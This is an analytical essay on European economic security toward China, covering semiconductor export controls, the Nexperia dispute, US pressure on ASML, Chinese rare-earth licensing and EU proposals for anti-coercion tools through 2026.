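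The Commission announced another expansion of EU export controls in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean single wafers and some advanced computing chips among the additions. The Council and the European Parliament had two months to object before the expansion could take effect.

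The EU did not follow the advice to leave immature technologies uncontrolled. Gehrke and Ringhof used technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in use. Below level 5, they argued, nobody can yet tell what a technology will be used for, and trade in it is often essential to research. They placed most quantum information technology below that level, but would have considered controls on quantum sensing, which is more mature and has clear military uses. Spain imposed controls on quantum computing in the same month, and the EU list has covered quantum computers and some of their cooling equipment since 2025. The field had advanced by then, and the list covers only computers above certain performance thresholds, but it applies to them whether or not anyone has found a use for them.

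### A vote on what to sell

The most ambitious proposal was for a new instrument that would let the EU restrict exports of a particular technology to a particular country, even if the technology had no military use. Existing law did not allow this. The dual-use regulation excludes purely commercial goods, such as most clean technology, and sanctions need unanimity. Under the proposal, a government or the Commission could suggest a control, the Commission would lead a joint analysis, and ministers would decide by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population. Gehrke and Ringhof meant it for a few well-defined cases, such as when an export would clearly help create a dependency that could be used against Europe.

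The EU has not adopted the proposal. In 2024 the European Commission asked whether the EU needed a faster way to introduce common controls, but left the question open. Governments have reason to hesitate, because a majority could restrict a product that only one of them makes. If they voted to control lithography exports, the Netherlands would bear most of the cost of protecting everyone, and the brief does not propose any compensation. But a Dutch minister under pressure from Washington or Beijing could truthfully say that the decision was not the Netherlands' alone.

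### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia showed the Netherlands the risks of acting alone, although it was not about export controls. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. In September 2025, just after Washington extended its restrictions to firms at least half-owned by blacklisted companies, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control over major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared losing technology and production to China. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

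Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers in several countries soon warned that production lines would stop. The Dutch suspended their order in November 2025, after China began allowing exports again, but the company remained divided. Its Chinese subsidiaries now report to Wingtech and have found other wafer suppliers, while the rest of the group is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

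In July 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that both governments had agreed to help the companies settle the matter through talks (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). By November, Nexperia was seeking $2bn in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. That month, an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the search for new investors, with fines of up to €300m if it does, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China and plans to appeal.

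Gehrke and Ringhof had warned in 2023 that China could use its production of older chips as leverage, and that one government's decision could expose the whole single market. The Nexperia case confirmed both warnings. However, their risk framework would not have applied, because it covered exports and the Dutch had intervened in how a company was run. ASML's strength did not protect the Netherlands either, because Europe's lead in lithography does not help a car factory that has run out of cheap transistors.

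### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have probably slowed China's chipmaking, but they have not stopped it. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the chip without EUV machines, using DUV machines to print the same layer several times. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of defects. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip.

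China's purchases also suggest that it cannot yet replace foreign equipment. It provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of those purchases may be stockpiling against future restrictions, so they are better evidence of China's present needs than of how long those needs will last.

The evidence on AI is harder to interpret because Chinese companies have got around the controls. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, describes large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and lax enforcement under President Trump. Chinese AI companies have also used data centres abroad, a practice the US Department of Commerce has now moved to block. These workarounds suggest that Chinese chips do not meet all their needs. Yet their models are good enough that Reiners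 thinks Europe benefits from the competition they give closed American laboratories. Because the companies had these workarounds, their success does not show what well-enforced controls would have done.

Critics argue that broad controls are self-defeating because they give Chinese manufacturers a protected market and a reason to develop faster. Roger Dassen, the finance chief of ASML, which has a great deal to lose from controls, made this argument in October 2026. Beijing did announce $143bn in support for its chip industry soon after the American rules of 2022. But it had wanted self-reliance long before then, and Gehrke and Ringhof trace the latest push to American action against Huawei and ZTE in 2018. Controls seem to have accelerated a project that China would have pursued anyway. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much time they gain and how Europe uses it.

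### Washington returns to ASML

Supporters of closer transatlantic controls argue that restrictions lose their effect if other countries' firms fill the gap, and Gehrke and Ringhof accept this. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The bill covers more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do and would restrict servicing of those already in China. A servicing ban would hurt much sooner than a ban on new sales, because existing factories need spare parts and engineers, while new sales affect future factories. It would also give Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate.

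IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9bn in sales is at risk. The bill looked unlikely to pass until the smuggling revelations of November 2026. By the middle of that month, it seemed set to become part of the annual defence bill, though Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to enforce it. He warns that forcing Europe to copy American policy would strengthen anti-American and pro-Chinese European politicians.

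The disagreement is partly about what controls are for. Since 2022 Washington has openly tried to keep as large a technological lead over China as possible. Gehrke and Ringhof wrote that Europe should restrict only what threatens its own security, and should not aim to limit another country's technological advancement. European governments broadly take this view, but the distinction is less clear than it sounds. The brief also recommends controlling lasers and optics to preserve Europe's lead in lithography, which would keep ASML ahead by keeping Chinese manufacturers behind. The security rule would still make a ban on ordinary commercial chips hard to justify, whereas the American controls of 2022 included common memory chips with no clear link to AI or modern weapons.

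The Dutch foreign ministry calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ECFR brief called for this kind of joint front, but the Dutch are assembling it during the dispute, without the agreed framework that was supposed to come first.

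## Should Europe align with Washington, hedge, or build its own leverage?

The dispute over ASML is part of a wider choice. Europe can align with Washington by adopting US restrictions on China. It can hedge, keeping working ties with both powers so that it depends on neither. Or it can build enough leverage to resist pressure from either. ECFR papers leaned towards working with Washington when Joe Biden took office in 2021, but have argued for European leverage since Donald Trump's return. EU leaders moved in the same direction in 2026, though they have asked for new powers more readily than they have used their existing ones.

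### The case for each

Supporters of alignment apply the case for joint export controls to all trade, since China would find it harder to resist pressure from the American and European markets together than from either alone. Europe also relies on American forces for its defence, and an ally that helps with China has a better claim to their protection. But these arguments assume that Washington keeps its commitments. At a November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi Jinping (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A government that had broken with Beijing to please Washington might then be more hostile to China than the United States was.

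Hedging appeals to countries with a lot of trade to lose. *EU-China Complementarity Reconsidered*, from the European Institute for Asian Studies (EIAS) in Brussels, puts EU–China goods trade at €732bn in 2024 and argues that neither side can treat the relationship as expendable. Hedging also keeps Europe out of quarrels it did not start. Critics think Europe too often hedges instead of making a decision. CER's *Europe needs to get real about China* criticises European strategies as "vague about ends and even vaguer about means".

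Building leverage means being able to hurt a country that uses trade, investment or supplies to force a government to change its policy, which is known as economic coercion. Europe could still trade with China and cooperate with the United States, but the 27 EU governments would have to accept some retaliation, which is why they have mostly put off building leverage.

### ECFR's answers since 2021

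On 30 December 2020, three weeks before Biden's inauguration, the EU and China agreed the outline of an investment deal. Andrew Small criticised it the next month in an ECFR article, *Europe's China deal: How not to work with the Biden administration*. According to ECFR's summary, Small argued that the mere prospect of a stronger transatlantic alliance had forced Beijing to make concessions, and that Europe failed to learn from this. The deal never took effect, because the European Parliament froze it after China sanctioned several of its members. *A new transatlantic bargain*, another ECFR paper from January 2021, proposed that Europeans carry more of the burden in return for a more equal partnership.

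In 2023, Gehrke and Ringhof still wanted Europe to work with Washington on export controls, but to use its own criteria for what threatened European security. After Trump's return, Gehrke's *Brussels hold'em* (March 2025) listed the measures the EU could use against American coercion. A year later, Gehrke and Nina Schmelzer listed those it could use against China.

In his recent work, Small still favours a coalition, but no longer one centred on the United States. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Small advised Europeans not to expect guidance or a grand bargain, and to manage their own exposure to China. He has also written that countries worried about both powers can protect each other only if they limit their separate deals with Beijing.

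Voters seem never to have wanted full alignment. In April 2023 ECFR polled 16,168 people in 11 EU countries about a possible US–China conflict over Taiwan. Sixty-two percent wanted their country to stay neutral, and 23% wanted it to support the United States. In a November 2025 ECFR poll of almost 26,000 people in 21 countries, only 16% of EU respondents called the United States an ally. But the Taiwan question is a poor guide to views on trade, because someone can want to stay out of a war and still favour tariffs. Most respondents in 2023 also opposed Chinese ownership of European infrastructure such as ports.

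### How de-risking became EU policy

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set out Europe's approach to China in a speech in Brussels on 30 March 2023. She said that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, and that Europe should de-risk instead. She proposed doing this by making European industry more competitive, using existing trade tools better, creating new ones for a few critical sectors, and coordinating with partners.

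In June 2023 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief turned this into a European Economic Security Strategy. It named four kinds of risk: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, technology leaks, and the use of economic dependence as a weapon. National leaders endorsed de-risking later that month and said the EU did not intend to decouple. De-risking appealed to them because they could all support the term without agreeing how much trade to give up.

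### Rare earths and the truce

Rare earths are metals used in the strong permanent magnets inside electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. Europe buys almost all of its supply from China. On 4 April 2025, days after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for some of these metals and magnets. Applicants had to hand over details of their customers, products and production methods. ECFR's *Lethal weapon* (July 2025) warned that China was collecting intelligence it could later use to target its restrictions more precisely.

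According to the same alert, Beijing was pressing hard enough to make companies comply but not hard enough to provoke a joint European response. Beijing wanted the EU to scrap its tariffs on Chinese electric cars, welcome Chinese investment and halt investigations into Chinese subsidies. The alert urged Paris and Berlin to back the Commission in public, because giving in would invite more sophisticated pressure.

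In October 2025 China extended the controls to technology for mining, processing and recycling rare earths, as well as to batteries and industrial machinery. China paused this second round for a year after Trump and Xi met on 30 October, but the April licensing rules stayed in force. In *Beijing Hold'em*, Gehrke and Schmelzer (2026) credit Washington's quick counter-escalation for the pause, although they also blame American policy for provoking the controls. European companies benefited from the deal, although the EU had not negotiated it.

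They draw from this the principle of "escalate to negotiate", which means imposing or threatening penalties until the other side prefers to talk. The truce only partly supports this principle. According to *Lethal weapon*, the first Chinese controls had already forced Washington to make concessions at talks in Geneva, so coercion had worked on the country that was supposed to show how to resist it. American pressure did bring a pause, which European diplomacy had not, but it didn't solve the original problem.

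On 9 November 2026, the day before the truce was due to expire, China extended its waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies until 10 January 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). The extension followed a September summit in Washington, where the two sides proposed tariff cuts, not yet finalised, on $60bn of goods. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the things that could upset the truce. Europe's supply of magnets therefore still depends partly on a dispute over chips between the US and China.

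### The argument against relying on de-risking

De-risking is a form of deterrence by denial, which discourages coercion by making it less effective. Gehrke and Schmelzer think it is necessary but cannot be enough, for three reasons. A new mine or magnet factory takes years, whereas a Chinese official can refuse a licence in a day. Private firms rarely pay for protection against political risks unless governments push them. Both great powers are also working against it, since Beijing wants Europe to depend on its industrial supply chains and Washington wants Europe to depend on American weapons, technology platforms and AI.

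The other difficulty is knowing where the weak points are. Before the 2025 dispute, few officials would have listed Nexperia as a critical supplier. Better intelligence would help, but governments will never identify every vulnerability, so they can't rely on study alone.

They therefore want to add deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging coercion by threatening to retaliate. They argue by analogy that removing four of the six bullets from a loaded gun does not make the person facing it safe.

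Japan's experience raises doubts about both approaches. It has worked for over a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths and is better than most at finding weak points. It also makes chipmaking materials that China would struggle to replace. Yet in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's comments on Taiwan, Beijing banned mineral exports to Japan and put dozens of Japanese companies on sanctions lists. Leverage is evidently not enough to deter Beijing, at least over Taiwan.

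### Europe's cards

ECFR's *Beijing hold’em* sorts the EU's options, or "cards", into four groups. Export restrictions could hurt China quickly by stopping production lines, but only where Europe supplies something hard to replace, and a few European firms would bear the lost sales. Import restrictions exploit China's need for foreign customers. They spread the cost over more countries and industries, but take longer to work and are less effective if China can sell its goods elsewhere.

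The third group covers critical infrastructure and cyber-security, including the exclusions that CSA2 would allow. Gehrke and Schmelzer say that governments should not trade these measures away, but that coercion could lead Europe to adopt them faster and apply them more widely. This makes them hard to use in negotiations. A threat works best if the other side can remove it by behaving better, but a government that excludes a supplier for security reasons can hardly readmit it in exchange for magnets.

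The last group, the "wildcards", includes consumer campaigns, limits on Chinese researchers' access to EU programmes and visas, and measures against Chinese banks in European capital markets.

Each card is rated on a ten-step escalation ladder. The first step covers private warnings, public signals and the opening of investigations. The tenth is a rupture, with near-embargo measures and near-total decoupling. Officials can use the ratings to match a response to the provocation and keep other measures in reserve. China already does something similar. It answered EU tariffs on its electric cars by investigating European brandy, wine and dairy products, a response the authors consider fairly proportionate, and kept rare earths in reserve for a bigger dispute.

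For the threats to deter anyone, the EU needs capability, clarity and credibility. It must be able to impose costs and bear those that follow, make clear what its red lines are and what will happen if someone crosses them, and convince Beijing that its response will be large, fast and united. Europe did badly on clarity and credibility in 2025, when it mostly sent diplomats to ask for licences and some governments sought deals for their own industries. It did better on capability, because the EU already had a law made for the purpose.

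That law is the anti-coercion instrument (ACI), in force since December 2023, which allows trade and investment countermeasures against a state that coerces the EU or a member. China's dispute with Lithuania made the law more urgent, but ECFR's *Tough trade* points out that China's warnings to German companies such as Continental left no written record. Unwritten threats are hard to prove, and a qualified majority of governments must find that coercion has taken place before the EU can retaliate under the ACI. China's rare-earth licensing was far easier to document, yet the EU did not use the ACI against it in 2025, which suggests that the main obstacle was political.

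The ACI could also get round the national control of dual-use exports that Gehrke and Ringhof had struggled with, by letting the EU impose its own temporary licences or quotas.

### Small's swarm

Small argues in *The art of the swarm* (June 2026) that Europe usually imposes one tariff or security restriction at a time, and that a single prominent measure gives Beijing a clear target. Beijing can then threaten the governments with the most to lose, and if enough of them back down, the measure fails.

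He proposes that the EU set six conditions for access to the single market, based on transparency, fair competition and reciprocity. Such rules can apply to every foreign company and still weigh most heavily on those that depend on hidden subsidies or a protected home market. The legal instruments would take years to build, so he wants the EU to use its many existing tools together in the meantime, as a "swarm".

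The EU could open a subsidy case against one firm, keep another out of a public tender and tighten a data rule for a third, all in the same month. No single measure would justify cutting off magnet supplies, and China would look like the aggressor if it did so anyway. Together, however, the measures could protect much of the market. If China did retaliate, the EU would gain the political justification and legal room for stronger, more lasting measures.

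The weakness is that Beijing may treat twenty small measures as one policy and answer them with one large restriction. Rare-earth licences suit that purpose because they affect so many industries at once. Small accepts this possibility but argues that retaliation would help to unite Europe. That may be true, but it did not happen in 2025.

His method is also hard to reconcile with Gehrke and Schmelzer's. They want red lines that Beijing can see in advance, whereas a swarm works better if no single step looks like a challenge. The EU could combine them by protecting its market through quiet, routine measures and saving public threats for cases of open coercion. It would have to keep the two separate, because a subsidy case is harder to answer when it looks like ordinary law enforcement than when it looks like punishment.

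### What the EU did in 2026

The Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act is close to conditional access. Chinese-linked investors might have to spend at least 1% of their global revenue on research in the EU, buy 30% of their components there and accept a 49% cap on their share of joint ventures, according to the Atlantic Council's *Europe has had enough of China’s export surge*. Governments disagreed about which suppliers should count as local. France wanted strict European content rules, while Germany and several Nordic countries wanted to include suppliers from the EU's 76 free-trade partners. The German version would cost less and give friendly countries a reason to cooperate, but it would make it easier for Chinese parts to enter through third countries.

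At their June summit, EU leaders argued past midnight about what the agenda called "global macroeconomic imbalances". The trade deficit with China was approaching €1bn a day, but Germany and Spain resisted a harder line (Brussels Signal, *EU leaders stop short of China trade crackdown despite mounting deficit*, 2026). The leaders asked the Commission to keep talking to trading partners and to consider new trade tools, and their conclusions did not name China. Von der Leyen then announced work on a "diversification instrument" (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission to develop diversification instrument, von der Leyen says*, 2026).

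New tools may be a way of postponing the decision. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Use What You Have* (2026), published the day before the summit, argued that new tools would take years and would not end the quarrels among governments or remove the risk of retaliation. It recommended using the EU's existing safeguard rules instead, with quotas for particular countries and higher tariffs on imports above them. Small would agree about using existing tools, but a safeguard covering a whole sector is the kind of large target he wants to avoid.

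In early October, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron wrote to von der Leyen proposing something much stronger: a power to restrict or entirely cut off a threatening trading partner's access to the single market. The press called it a "kill-switch". China Observers' *The EU's Chinese October* (2026) highlights the voting rule, under which measures would go ahead unless a qualified majority voted to stop them.

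This would make measures harder to block. When a measure needs a qualified majority in favour, four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can stop it. Germany and Spain together have about 30%, so they would need only two partners, one of them fairly large. Under the reversed rule, opponents would need 15 governments representing 65% of the population. The change would do more for the EU's credibility than another list of countermeasures, because Beijing could no longer defeat a proposal by frightening a few governments. Germany's signature is striking after its caution in June, though it is easier to support a future power than to vote for a tariff now.

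Days later Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič returned from Beijing with a cap on Chinese hybrid cars and a list of "shared understandings". According to Liu (2026), in *EU's 'talk-while-fighting' approach on China trade 'counterproductive'*, China's Global Times describes a 16-point consensus that includes export controls. The sequence looks like a small success for "escalate to negotiate", but the letter may have added little, because talks had been under way since June with an October deadline. Euronews' *EU’s China trade breakthrough risks taking pressure off Beijing* (2026) reported that some in Brussels feared the deal would take pressure off Beijing.

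The leaders kept up some pressure at their summit on 15 and 16 October by calling for new protective instruments against unfair trade practices, according to dpa-AFX's *China im Visier* (2026). A week later the Commission was still considering how to approach the next round of talks.

### Would it cost more than it is worth?

Some critics think Europe overestimates its leverage. Li (2026), in *EU should think twice before weaponising its market against China*, argues that a big market does not in itself provide coercive power, which requires imposing costs the other side cannot avoid and withstanding its retaliation. EUISS's *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (2026) counters that Europe has more leverage than it thinks. China's reliance on exports supports that view, but Europe would suffer sooner. A factory without magnets may stop within weeks, while lost sales in Europe would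 hurt China over months and could be partly redirected to other markets. Gehrke and Schmelzer concede that import restrictions are slow. Europe would therefore need stockpiles and second suppliers to give it time to use its leverage, so punishment depends on the slow work of de-risking more than their gun comparison suggests.

Retaliation would also fall unevenly, because Beijing chooses its targets. When it put 14 European entities under export controls in July 2026 over the EU's Russia-related sanctions, those entities suffered for a policy made for all 27 members. Gehrke and Schmelzer admit that uncertainty about who will be hurt has held Europe back. They point to import restrictions, which spread the burden more widely, and to EU emergency powers that could soften the effects, but neither would fully reassure a German carmaker with factories in China.

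Supporters of managed coexistence argue that the present arrangement, though flawed, costs less than a trade war would. Gehrke and Schmelzer reply that doing nothing is also expensive, because Chinese competition is destroying European industry. *The European Union faces "China Shock 2.0"* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, cites a European Central Bank estimate that this competition eliminated about 240,000 industrial jobs in Europe between 2015 and 2022. That is roughly 34,000 a year in a manufacturing workforce of some 30 million, which is painful for particular towns but far from a collapse of European industry. But the estimate stops before the recent surge in Chinese exports, so current losses are probably larger.

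ECFR's *How China’s silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself* argues that if governments drop a policy because they fear retaliation, Beijing gets what it wants without doing anything. Trade figures don't capture this harm. China's newer export rules give governments more to fear. A South Korean battery plant in Poland, for example, could soon need a Chinese licence because of a single rare-earth input. The argument is persuasive where officials have a measure ready and shelve it after a threat. It is harder to apply when a government thinks a tariff would cost its own consumers too much, because the two kinds of restraint look the same from outside.
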